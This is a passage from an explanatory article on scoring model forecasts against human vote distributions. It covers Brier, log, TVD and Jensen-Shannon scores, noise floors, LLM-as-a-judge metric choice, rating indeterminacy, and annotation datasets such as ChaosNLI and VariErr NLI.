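A serious practical problem with the log score is that it becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chooses. Chatbots that write out their estimates can easily put 0% on an unpopular answer. Researchers usually replace zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the score. If a model is always certain of the majority answer, and an average of 35% of people per item choose a different one, a minimum probability of 0.01 gives a log score of about 2.3 bits, while a minimum of 0.0001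 gives 4.7 bits.

### Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence

TVD is the easiest of these measures to interpret. As Baan and colleagues explain, it equals the largest error the model makes about any event. If the TVD is 0.25, the forecast's probability for any event, such as a person picking one of the first two options, is off by at most 25 percentage points. Errors with the same total give the same TVD, whether they are concentrated on a few options or spread over many.

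Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(s, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r), \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}(s + q)$$

It has the same value whichever distribution comes first and, with base-2 logarithms, lies between 0 and 1. It can't become infinite, because $r$ is above zero wherever either distribution is. This makes it convenient for models that assign zero probability to some answers, but it is harder to interpret than TVD.

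Both measures are zero only when the model matches the reference exactly. If the reference were the true population shares, a model would score best by reporting them. When the reference is estimated from a limited number of votes, reporting the true shares is not guaranteed to score best.

### Correlation between model and human variance

Someone who wants to flag disputed items for human review may care less about exact shares than about which items divide people. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measures this with what it calls variance correlation. On a yes-or-no item where a share $p$ of people say yes, the variance of the answers is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at an even split and zero when everyone agrees. Variance correlation is the Pearson correlation, over all items, between this variance and the variance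 computed from the model's estimate of $p$.

A high variance correlation means the model is less certain on items that divide people more, but its probabilities can still be wrong. A model that swaps the "yes" and "no" shares on every item gets a perfect correlation, because 20% and 80% have the same variance. So does a model whose variances are all half as large as people's. Variance correlation is not proper, because many wrong forecasts score as well as the true one.

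Ni and colleagues report it together with the average absolute error, which for yes-or-no items is the same as TVD, and show that the two measures can conflict. Suppose 33% of people say yes to one item and 40% to another. A model that estimates 40% and 33% has an average error of 0.07 but gets the order of the two items wrong. A model that estimates 15% and 40% has a larger average error, 0.09, but correctly identifies the second item as more divisive.

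Having few votes per item also limits the correlation even a perfect model can reach. In a dataset where half the items divide people 90 to 10 and half 60 to 40, with five votes on each, many of the 60–40 items will look nearly unanimous by chance, and some 90–10 items will look divided. A model that predicted every true share exactly would have an expected variance correlation of only about 0.60. A reported correlation of 0.5 could therefore be close to the maximum or far from it, depending on the number of votes.

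### Three models on three items

Three invented items each have three answer options and enough votes that sampling error doesn't matter. The votes split 90–10–0 on the first, 55–45–0 on the second and 50–45–5 on the third. One model matches the vote shares, another always assigns 100% probability to the most popular answer, and a third assigns one third to each option.

| Average score | Matches the votes | Certain of the majority | Always uniform |
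|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0 | 0.293 | 0.260 |
| KL divergence from the votes (bits) | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.212 | 0.202 |
| TVD | 0 | 0.350 | 0.394 |
| Variance correlation | 1 | undefined | undefined |

The model that matches the votes always ranks first, but the order of the other two changes. TVD ranks the certain model second, while the Brier score and both divergences rank the uniform model second. On the 55–45–0 item, the certain model is off by 0.45 on each of two options. The uniform model's errors are spread over all three, so squaring reduces them more. Variance correlation cannot rank the certain and uniform models because neither varies its uncertainty from item to item.

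The order also depends on which items a dataset contains. With three options, a model that is certain of every majority answer gets a better Brier score than a uniform forecast exactly when the majority's average share is above two thirds. That share is 65% in this example but about 75% on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, so the certain model would beat the uniform forecast there. A benchmark made up mostly of easy items can therefore give a respectable Brier score to a model that ignores disagreement. The log score does not have this problem, because one dissenting vote on any item gives the certain model an infinite score.

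### When each item has only a few votes

Most datasets have far fewer than 100 votes per item. In the extreme case a single person votes on an item that would divide the population 70 to 30. If the model gives the popular answer a probability $q$, the TVD is $1-q$ when the voter chooses that answer and $q$ when the voter chooses the other. The expected TVD is

$$0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

It keeps falling as $q$ rises. The truthful forecast of 0.7 has an expected TVD of 0.42, while complete certainty has only 0.30. The Brier score is $2(1-q)^2$ or $2q^2$, depending on the vote, so its expected value is

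$$0.7 \cdot 2(1-q)^2 + 0.3 \cdot 2q^2$$

This gives 0.42 for the truthful forecast and 0.60 for certainty, which is the right order. The same calculation for all four scores gives:

| Expected score with one vote | Forecast of 0.7 | Forecast of 1.0 | Best possible forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Log score (bits) | 0.88 | infinite | 0.70 |
| TVD | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
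| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises complete certainty here, but it still gives a better score to a forecast of 0.82 than to the true probability. When each item has only one vote, neither Jensen-Shannon divergence nor total variation distance (TVD) is a proper score.

More votes reduce the problem but don't remove it at once. On a two-option item, TVD is the distance between the model's probability and the observed share. Forecasting the median of the possible observed shares minimizes the expected distance, whereas forecasting their mean minimizes the expected squared distance. The mean is always the true share, here 0.7, but the median can differ. With five votes, the popular answer gets three or fewer 47% of the time and four or fewer 83% of the time, so the median is four out of five, or 0.8. A forecast of 0.8 therefore has an expected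 TVD of 0.167, which is better than the truthful forecast's 0.173.

That difference is small, but it is larger on items with more agreement. With five votes, putting 100% on the majority answer minimises expected TVD whenever more than 87% of people agree, because the most likely result is then five identical votes. With three votes, the threshold is 79%. The bias can also favour underconfidence. For the 70–30 item with three votes, the best-scoring forecast is two thirds, slightly below the true 70%.

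Baan and colleagues write that their distribution error, which is a TVD, is a proper scoring rule. That is true only if the reference is the population's real distribution. TVD is improper when the reference is a sample of votes, and with one vote per item, a fully certain forecast gets the best expected score whenever there is a single most popular answer. Their own results are hardly affected, because on a two-option item with $m$ votes, the forecast with the lowest expected TVD is always within $1/m$ of the truth, which is 0.01 for the 100 votes they used. The claim would mislead someone who applied the same measure to three or five votes per item, or trained a model to minimise it.

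### The noise floor of the Brier score

Even a perfect model will not have a Brier score of zero, because the votes are a sample. The observed share $s_k$ of $m$ independent random votes has mean $\pi_k$ and variance $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)/m$, which determine the size of this unavoidable error.

For any fixed number $q_k$, the expected squared distance from $s_k$ is the squared distance from its mean plus its variance:

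$$\mathbb{E}\,(q_k - s_k)^2 = (q_k - \pi_k)^2 + \frac{\pi_k(1-\pi_k)}{m}$$

Adding up the options, and using the fact that the true shares sum to 1, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,B(q, s) = \sum_k (q_k - \pi_k)^2 + \frac{1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2}{m}$$

The first term is the model's real error, and the second is the noise floor, which does not depend on the model. The first term is zero only when $q = \pi$, so the Brier score is strictly proper for any number of votes.

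| Votes per item | Floor for a 90–10 split | Floor for a 70–30 split | Floor for an even three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
| 100 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 | 0.0067 |

All models tested on the same votes have the same noise floor, so it doesn't affect the expected differences between their scores, but it distorts comparisons between datasets. A model that assigns 80% to the majority answer on every 70–30 item has a real error of 0.02. Its expected Brier score is 0.104 on a dataset with five votes per item and 0.024 on one with 100, although its forecasts are equally good. The floor also makes improvements look smaller than they are. In the cyberbullying study by Bisharat and colleagues, fitting a flexible adjustment to votes roughly halved the Brier score but removed two thirds of the error above the noise floor.

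To subtract the floor, one must estimate it, since the true shares are unknown. Simply putting the observed shares into the formula gives too low a figure, because a small sample tends to look more unanimous than the population. The expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[1 - \sum_k s_k^2\Bigr] = \frac{m-1}{m}\Bigl(1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2\Bigr)$$

Dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$ exactly cancels this shortfall, so an unbiased estimate of the model's real error is

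$$B(q, s) - \frac{1 - \sum_k s_k^2}{m-1}$$

Suppose five votes split 4 to 1 and the model assigns 70% to the majority answer. The Brier score is 0.02 and the estimated floor is 0.08, so the corrected score is −0.06. Negative values on single items are normal. Over many items, the average approaches the real error, which is zero for a perfect model.

The correction needs at least two votes per item, because a single vote always looks unanimous. With enough items, one vote per item is enough to rank models by Brier score, but not to tell how far the best model is from perfect. The derivation also assumes that voters are independent draws from one population. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because even the voters in a single experiment may come from groups with different opinions. If a dataset's creators recruit a fixed number of people from each group, the true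 floor is lower than the formula gives.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score combines different kinds of failure. When each item has one vote, one can separate them by grouping items on which the model makes the same forecast. Let $w_g$ be the fraction of items in group $g$, $\bar{s}_{gk}$ the share of votes for answer $k$ within the group, and $\bar{s}_k$ its share over the whole dataset. Then

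$$B = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g \sum_k (q_{gk} - \bar{s}_{gk})^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g w_g \sum_k (\bar{s}_{gk} - \bar{s}_k)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{1 - \sum_k \bar{s}_k^2}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures the difference between the model's forecasts and people's votes in each group, so lower values are better, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the model separates items on which people vote differently, so higher values are better. Uncertainty is the score from forecasting the overall vote shares for every item, and it does not depend on the model.

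Suppose the equal mix of 90–10 and 60–40 items used earlier consists of comments that most people call toxic, so 75% of all votes are "toxic". The table gives expected values for three models, one of which predicts 100% for the 90–10 comments and 80% for the 60–40 comments.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the votes | 0 | 0.045 | 0.375 | 0.330 |
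| Always says 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Says 100% and 80% | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.375 | 0.380 |

The overconfident model has the worst score, slightly behind the model that forecasts 75% for every comment. But it distinguishes the two kinds of comment perfectly, and a simple adjustment after training would give it the best possible score. No adjustment could do this for the constant forecast, which gets a perfect sampled-vote ECE because ECE measures only reliability.

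Even the model that matches the votes scores 0.330. This is the average disagreement within items, which a model cannot reduce if it sees only the comment and not who is voting. The uncertainty term is higher, at 0.375, because it also includes the differences between items, which a model can learn to predict.

### What metric choice changes for automated judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as a judge to grade other models' output for qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness. To decide whether a judge can replace people, they compare its ratings with human ones. Studies from 2024 and 2025 show that the measure they choose for this comparison can reverse the conclusion.

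Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, studied measures of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had Claude 3 Sonnet label sentence pairs from MNLI, which has five human labels per item and covers the same task as ChaosNLI, then grouped the items by how much people agreed.

| Items | Share of dataset | Alpha among people | Alpha between the human and model majorities |
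|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One person dissents | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| More dissent | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

On the whole dataset, the model seems to agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion produced by the items people disagree on. When two people disagree on an item, a random third label either matches one of them, which raises agreement, or matches neither, which leaves it unchanged. In their simulations, when enough items were uncertain, even random labels appeared to agree with people better than people agreed with each other.

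The comparison within each row of the table is less informative than it looks. Alpha among people is 1.00 in one row because the researchers selected the unanimous items, and close to zero in another because they selected the most divided ones. Any realistic judge would score below people on the unanimous items and above them on the most divided ones. The more useful result is that the model contradicted all five annotators on 11% of the unanimous items. Those are probably real errors, and the overall figure didn't show them.

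The ranking of judges can also depend on the measure used. In one test by Elangovan and colleagues, three judges rated the relevance of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5, and three experts had also rated each summary. G-Eval is an earlier automated system for grading text. Spearman's correlation compares only how the judge and the experts order the summaries.

| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha | Spearman's correlation | Binned Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) |
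|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

G-Eval is the worst judge by alpha but practically tied for best by Spearman's correlation. Such results can occur when a judge that rates every summary a point too low still puts them in the right order, because alpha counts every shifted rating as a disagreement. A developer's choice of metric could therefore determine whether they accept or reject G-Eval.

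The last column is a measure that Elangovan and colleagues propose for matters of perception, where one correct rating may not exist. They group items by the median or most frequent human rating, pool all human ratings and all judge ratings in each group, and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two pools:

$$\mathrm{JS}_b = \sum_r \frac{|B_r|}{n}\,\mathrm{JS}(P^{\text{human}}_r, P^{\text{judge}}_r)$$

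Here $B_r$ is the group of items with human rating $r$. Pooling makes the measure usable with only three ratings per item, but it allows errors within a group to cancel, as they do in ECE. The model that always predicts 75% would have an expected binned divergence close to zero on the toxic comments above. Elangovan and colleagues admit that the measure can hide large errors on individual items, and recommend reporting it with agreement scores for the items that people agree on.

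In another of their tests, people and models compared answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 53% of 38 comparisons. Of the model judges, Claude 3 Sonnet chose it in 45% and GPT-4 in 74%. Sonnet was closer to the human rate and had the lower binned divergence (0.13 against 0.18), but GPT-4 agreed with the human majority in more comparisons (61% against 50%). That gap in agreement is four comparisons and could easily be chance. Still, the example shows that a judge can come close to the overall human preference rate while often disagreeing with people about which answer is better.

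### When one rater would accept several answers

All the scores so far assume that a vote records what the voter thinks. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A rater may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment, depending on how they read the instructions, but the form allows only one answer. The paper calls this rating indeterminacy and proposes asking raters for a response set, which is every rating they find reasonable.

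Forced-choice votes don't show a rater's response set, meaning all the answers the rater finds reasonable. Suppose half the votes on a comment are "toxic" and half are "not toxic". Half the raters may find only "toxic" reasonable and the other half only "not toxic", or every rater may find both reasonable and pick at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced-choice votes can distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers fit.

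This matters for judges because people and models may resolve the same doubt differently. Suppose 60% of raters accept both answers and 40% accept only "not toxic", and a judge accepts the same sets of answers at the same rates. If, when forced to pick one, people who accept both choose "toxic" a quarter of the time and the judge does so three quarters of the time, people's votes will be 15% "toxic" and the judge's 45%. The TVD between them is 0.30, though they agree completely about which ratings are reasonable. A proper score such as the Brier score would penalise the judge too, because it would measure the distance to the wrong target. Guerdan and colleagues find that Jensen-Shannon divergence on forced-choice ratings, which Elangovan and colleagues use, is unreliable for the same reason.

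Their alternative is to estimate, for each answer, the probability that a rater's response set includes it. They then compare people's probabilities with the judge's by mean squared error. The probabilities need not sum to 1, since a response set may contain several answers. In effect, this is a separate Brier score for each answer, so it remains proper for the new target.

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They found that judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In a version of the analysis with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity by response sets but second worst by forced-choice agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice, but it was 30% less consistent than Mistral Small was with the decisions that human response sets would lead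 to.

An earlier version of the paper shows how much such results depend on assumptions. The toxicity data come from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments whose raters made forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model the response sets. They assumed that a fraction $\beta$ of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then checked how often each judge led to the same decision as people about which comments to remove, with this result for the two judges:

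| Assumed $\beta$ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the better judge if few raters had unstated doubts, and Mistral Small is better if many did. The range from 0.06 to 1.00 suggests that Mistral Small would have removed nearly every comment, which is correct only if almost every comment counts as toxic for enough people. We can't determine the right value of $\beta$ from the votes alone.

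The choice of measure had equally large effects in the same analysis. KL divergence selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet when computed in one direction and Mistral Small when computed in the other, whatever the value of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, mean squared error on response sets also selected Mistral Small, whose decisions matched people's only 6% of the time. A judge's probabilities can have the smallest average error and still fall on the wrong side of the threshold for most comments. If the judge will decide which comments to remove, it is therefore safer to test those decisions directly as well.

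The easiest remedy is to change the rating form. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding an option such as "maybe" for raters to choose whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, so that a single choice records the whole response set. In their simulations, judges selected using one rating per item on such a form were as good as those selected using three ratings per item on an ordinary form. If only forced-choice ratings exist, the earlier version recommends comparing full distributions rather than majority labels. Going from one rating per item to three improved judge selection more than changing the measure did.

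## Which datasets record human disagreement, and how far can their votes be trusted?

The scores above take the vote distribution as given, but how divided the voters appear depends partly on the choice of items, how the voters were recruited and what instructions they received. A vote against the majority can also be a mistake rather than a different opinion.

### What people disagree about

ChaosNLI, built by Nie and colleagues, records disagreement about what a text implies. It has three parts. Two use items from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI and the task described earlier, in which annotators decide whether a statement is definitely correct given a context. In the third, which uses items from αNLI, annotators read the beginning and end of a story and choose which of two events better explains the ending. In one story, Uncle Jock can't believe he is rich, and a year later he is poor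 again. Of the 100 annotators, 48 chose the explanation that he spent his money on extravagant things, and 52 chose that he managed his finances badly. Both explanations fit the story, so the annotators may have split almost evenly only because the form allowed one choice, not because they disagreed.

CIFAR-10H records disagreement about what a picture shows. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements on 10,000 low-resolution photographs, each belonging to one of ten categories such as "deer" or "truck". They welcomed the low resolution because people make so few errors on sharp pictures that a small number of votes would reveal little. Many votes against the majority are therefore mistakes about what was photographed, though they do show which pictures are hard to identify.

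In other datasets, people apply categories whose boundaries are partly personal, so two annotators can understand a text the same way and still disagree about whether it is hateful or unsafe. GoEmotions (Demszky et al., 2020) contains Reddit comments that annotators labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. The Gab Hate Corpus (Kennedy et al.) contains hate-speech labels for posts from the social network Gab. For HelpSteer2 (Nvidia, 2024), people rated chatbot responses for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. For DICES (Aroyo et al., 2023), they judged whether conversations with a chatbot were safe.

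Survey questions about opinion and moral choice have no correct answer, so an unpopular answer is not a mistake, though people can still misread a question or click carelessly. OpinionQA (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) is built from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One question asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, with answers from "a great deal" to "not at all". GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses international surveys, and one of its questions is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The Moral Machine (Awad and colleagues, 2018) is a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

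| Dataset | Item | Items | Votes per item | Voters | How items were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (SNLI and MNLI parts) | Context and statement, 3 options | 3,113 | 100 | Screened crowd workers | Exactly 3 of 5 earlier annotators chose the majority label |
| ChaosNLI (αNLI part) | Story with 2 possible explanations | 1,532 | 100 | Screened crowd workers | Whole development set |
| CIFAR-10H | Small photograph, 10 categories | 10,000 | About 51 | Crowd workers | Whole test set |
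| GoEmotions | Reddit comment, 27 emotions or neutral | About 58,000 | 3 or 5 | English speakers in India | Filtered and balanced sample |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Social media post | About 27,700 | At least 3 | Trained annotators | Sample of Gab posts |
| HelpSteer2 | Chatbot response, 5 rating scales | About 21,000 | 3 to 5 | Annotators in the US | Mostly prompts that chatbot users had shared |
| DICES | Chatbot conversation, safe or unsafe | 990 and 350 | 60–70 and 123 | People in the US and India; US only for the smaller set | Conversations meant to provoke unsafe replies |
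| OpinionQA | Survey question | 1,498 | Thousands | Survey panel of US adults | Pew surveys |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey question | 2,556 | Often 1,000 or more per country | National survey samples | Two international survey series |
| Moral Machine | Driverless-car dilemma | Computer-generated | About 40 million votes in total | Online volunteers | Software varied nine factors |

Unlike the other datasets, the Moral Machine uses software to vary the number, age and other characteristics of the people at risk from one dilemma to the next. Researchers use it mainly to estimate how much each factor changes people's choices, rather than to measure how people's votes split on a particular dilemma.

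### How the choice of items changes the level of disagreement

For the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. This makes divided items much more common than in the source datasets. If a share $p$ of people would choose one of two answers, the chance that five votes split 3 to 2 is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 10p^2(1-p)^3 = 10p^2(1-p)^2$$

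An item that splits people 50–50 has a 63% chance of passing this filter, one that splits them 70–30 has a 44% chance, and one that splits them 90–10 has an 8% chance. Items that split the five annotators 2–2–1 could not pass because they had no majority label.

The filter also lets through items that seemed divided only because they had just five votes. For one item, annotators read that a man sees Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols, then judged the statement that he has spotted Adrin preparing to fire. Three of the five original annotators chose "neither", but 94 of the 100 new ones chose "definitely correct". The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

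In a pilot, Nie and colleagues also collected 50 votes on each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. Their average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. The share of divided items in these two parts of ChaosNLI therefore does not show how often people disagree about ordinary sentences. The αNLI part is more informative about its source because it includes the whole development set. There, most items are either nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. (Baan and colleagues describe the whole of ChaosNLI as borderline items, but this is true only of the SNLI and MNLI parts.)

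The choice of items affects how good models look. Nie and colleagues tested nine language models from 2018–2020, measuring how far their probabilities were from the votes by Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence defined earlier. On the MNLI part, every model was slightly further from the votes (0.31 to 0.32) than a uniform forecast, which gives each option one third (0.30). On the SNLI part, the models scored between 0.22 and 0.24 and the uniform forecast 0.38. The models' accuracy also fell from about 90% on the items with most agreement to about 50% on the most divided. The models would probably have beaten the uniform forecast on the MNLI part too if it had included items on which people agree.

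CIFAR-10H has the opposite bias. *Human-in-the-loop*, a 2023 study of classification difficulty, reports that people agree on most of its images and are uncertain about a smaller number. A model's average score on CIFAR-10H therefore depends mostly on images that hardly anyone disputes. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting results separately for each level of disagreement.

### What three to five votes can show

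An item that divides the population 70 to 30 looks unanimous 37% of the time with three votes and 17% of the time with five. This affects scores and also makes it hard for a model to learn which items are contested.

*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) compares training RoBERTa on majority labels with training it on targets that reflect the annotators' votes. The training data were about 42,000 posts from two hate-speech datasets, one with three votes per post and the other with one to five. The vote-based targets slightly improved the model's calibration and brought its predictions slightly closer to the votes, but it remained highly confident on many posts that divided the annotators. Khurana and colleagues suggest that three to five votes may be too few for a model to learn how a crowd would divide.

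The method for turning votes into probabilities may also have mattered. Because there were so few votes, it used a softmax of the raw counts instead of simple vote shares. A softmax depends only on the difference between the counts, so a single vote, a 2–1 split and a 3–2 split all become 73% to 27%, although a 3–2 split is much better evidence of disagreement than a single vote.

Collecting many votes from each annotator is an alternative to collecting many votes on each item. Khurana and colleagues selected annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 posts in the Gab Hate Corpus or another hate-speech dataset and trained a small model to imitate each one. They combined these models into a simulated crowd and had the main classifier abstain when its probabilities were far from the crowd's. On hate speech, this worked about as well as existing ways of deciding when to abstain. On natural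 language inference, where they could train on ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item, their method beat the alternatives. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the extra votes caused the better result. A few prolific annotators may also be a poor substitute for a larger crowd.

Some datasets have more votes on items where raters disagreed. GoEmotions has two extra raters for comments on which the first three had no emotion in common. HelpSteer2 also has extra ratings for some disputed responses, but its main scores average only the three ratings that agree best, which removes dissent. Nvidia released the individual ratings separately. Plank urges all dataset builders to publish individual votes, even if only for a small subset, along with information about the annotators and the procedure. Without individual votes, nobody can tell whether an average of 2 on a 0-to-4 scale came from three people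 who all chose 2 or from three who chose 0, 2 and 4.

### Screening out careless annotators

When annotators may legitimately disagree, a vote against the majority doesn't show that someone was careless. Nie and colleagues therefore tested workers on items with an obvious answer. To find these, they collected 50 votes per candidate item and kept the items on which more than 95% agreed. Before labelling any real items, workers had to answer five easy ones correctly and then get at least 75% right on 10 to 12 practice items. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden test, and workers who fell below 75% or gave four wrong answers in a row lost access. For the SNLI and MNLI parts, 40% of workers failed the entry test and 14% were blocked later.

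The remaining workers' accuracy on the easy items levelled off at about 92%, so even careful workers gave an unexpected answer about 8% of the time on items where almost everyone agrees. Mistakes alone could explain a 92 to 8 split, but could not plausibly explain a 60 to 40 split.

Nie and colleagues also had a separate group of annotators cast another 100 votes per item on 200 items from each part. The two groups' vote distributions were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart in Jensen-Shannon distance, so the vote shares are highly reproducible. The majority labels were less stable. The two groups agreed on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. When the votes are nearly even, a few of them can change the label that the usual calibration test treats as correct.

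Votes can be reproducible and still contain mistakes. If 8% of the votes on every item are mistakes, a second group will probably make them at the same rate. Separating mistakes from disagreement requires information about why people voted as they did.

### Explanations and second thoughts

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected annotators' reasons for their labels on 500 items drawn at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Four annotators, at least three of them students of computational linguistics, could give each item several labels but had to explain each label in one sentence. They wrote 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

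A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accept their own explanation for it. For example, one item in the dataset pairs the context that newspaper preprints may cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the statement that they can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely correct | Restates the price of $5 | All four reject it, including its writer |
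| Neither | The context gives only the lowest price (two annotators) | All four accept both explanations |
| Definitely incorrect | The context mentions cents, not $5 | Its writer and one other reject it; two accept it |

Only "neither" remains under this definition. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report a peer check, in which an explanation passes if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. "Definitely incorrect" also remains under that check, even though the person who chose it no longer believes it.

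Over the whole dataset, the annotators withdrew 129 of the 878 different labels they had given:

| Label | Before checking | After self-check | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely correct | 263 | 210 | 20% |
| Neither | 403 | 380 | 6% |
| Definitely incorrect | 212 | 159 | 25% |

Most errors were thus claims that the context settled the matter when it did not. But the items still had an average of 1.5 accepted labels each, so much of the variation survived a careful second look. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified errors on 188 of the 500 items. Since only 129 labels meet their definition of an error, the larger number presumably counts items with at least one withdrawn explanation.)

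Annotator agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 before checking to 0.50 after the self-check and 0.69 after the peer check. The last figure is high partly because the peer check discards labels that other people reject, which necessarily raises agreement. On contested questions, a peer check could also remove a minority's considered view. The self-check avoids this, but it misses mistakes that annotators repeat, and an annotator may abandon a defensible reading after seeing that three others disagree.

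The procedure is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round, or three minutes per item, and another 15 hours on the second. By comparison, the median ChaosNLI worker spent 13 seconds on an MNLI item. With only four annotators, VariErr NLI can show which labels are defensible but not how many people would choose each one.

Using a language model to find the errors would cost less. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several systems to rank the 878 labels by how likely they were to be wrong. GPT-4 did best but fell short of people, and older methods, such as those that track how a classifier learns each item, did much worse. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write the explanations as well as check them. If researchers then use the cleaned votes to test similar models, the test may be circular, because votes that those models rate as implausible will be missing.

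### Disagreement from items and from annotators

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed VariErr NLI to find out whether disagreement comes mainly from difficult items or from differences between people. They modelled the probability $P$ that one annotator, the judge, accepts an explanation that another annotator, the writer, gave for an item:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \text{writer} + \text{judge} + \text{item} + \text{pair}$$

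The pair term represents whether a particular judge is unusually sympathetic to a particular writer. When every term is at its average, the model gives a 91% chance of acceptance. The table shows how much that chance falls when one term is a standard deviation less favourable than average.

| Less favourable term | Standard deviation | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.13 | 89% |
| Pair | 0.48 | 86% |
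| Item | 0.97 | 78% |
| Judge | 1.08 | 76% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators have individual, internally consistent interpretations rather than making errors about one shared truth. By their own criterion, this would require variation between writers and between pairs to be much larger than variation between items, but it is smaller. Only the judges vary as much as the items do, and that may reflect how high their standards for explanations are. The model also includes people's judgements of their own explanations, which may account for some of the pair effect. All the estimates of differences between people are based on only four annotators.

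The result also depends on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, items varied more (standard deviation 0.74) than annotators (0.30). When they counted only labels that people later withdrew, annotators varied more (1.19) than items (0.05). The second result mainly shows that some annotators change their minds more than others, not that they started with different interpretations.

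### Instructions

ChaosNLI told annotators to choose the best category if they felt uncertain, and warned that an automatic system would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify those who scored too low. Annotators who missed a hidden test item saw the expected answer. These measures discourage carelessness, but they also give annotators a reason to choose the answer they think others will choose, which would make the votes understate disagreement.

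The form also determines what annotators can express. In VariErr NLI, they could choose several labels or "I don't know", which they chose 331 times. A ChaosNLI worker with the same doubts had to pick one label. The two datasets share items but differ in both instructions and annotators, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) tested how instructions affect agreement by having different groups label the same posts for hate speech. People who gave their personal opinion agreed with each other far less than people who followed detailed guidelines. Both sets of votes can be accurate, but the first measures what people find hateful, while the second measures whether a post breaks a particular set of rules. A model asked for the share of people who find a post hateful should therefore not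 be scored against votes from people following guidelines.

### Whose votes count

A vote distribution describes only the raters who voted, even when the dataset's name suggests people in general. GoEmotions consists of comments from Reddit, whose largest group of users is American, but its raters lived in India. They may have missed some slang and cultural references, and their votes may not match the reactions of the comments' intended readers.

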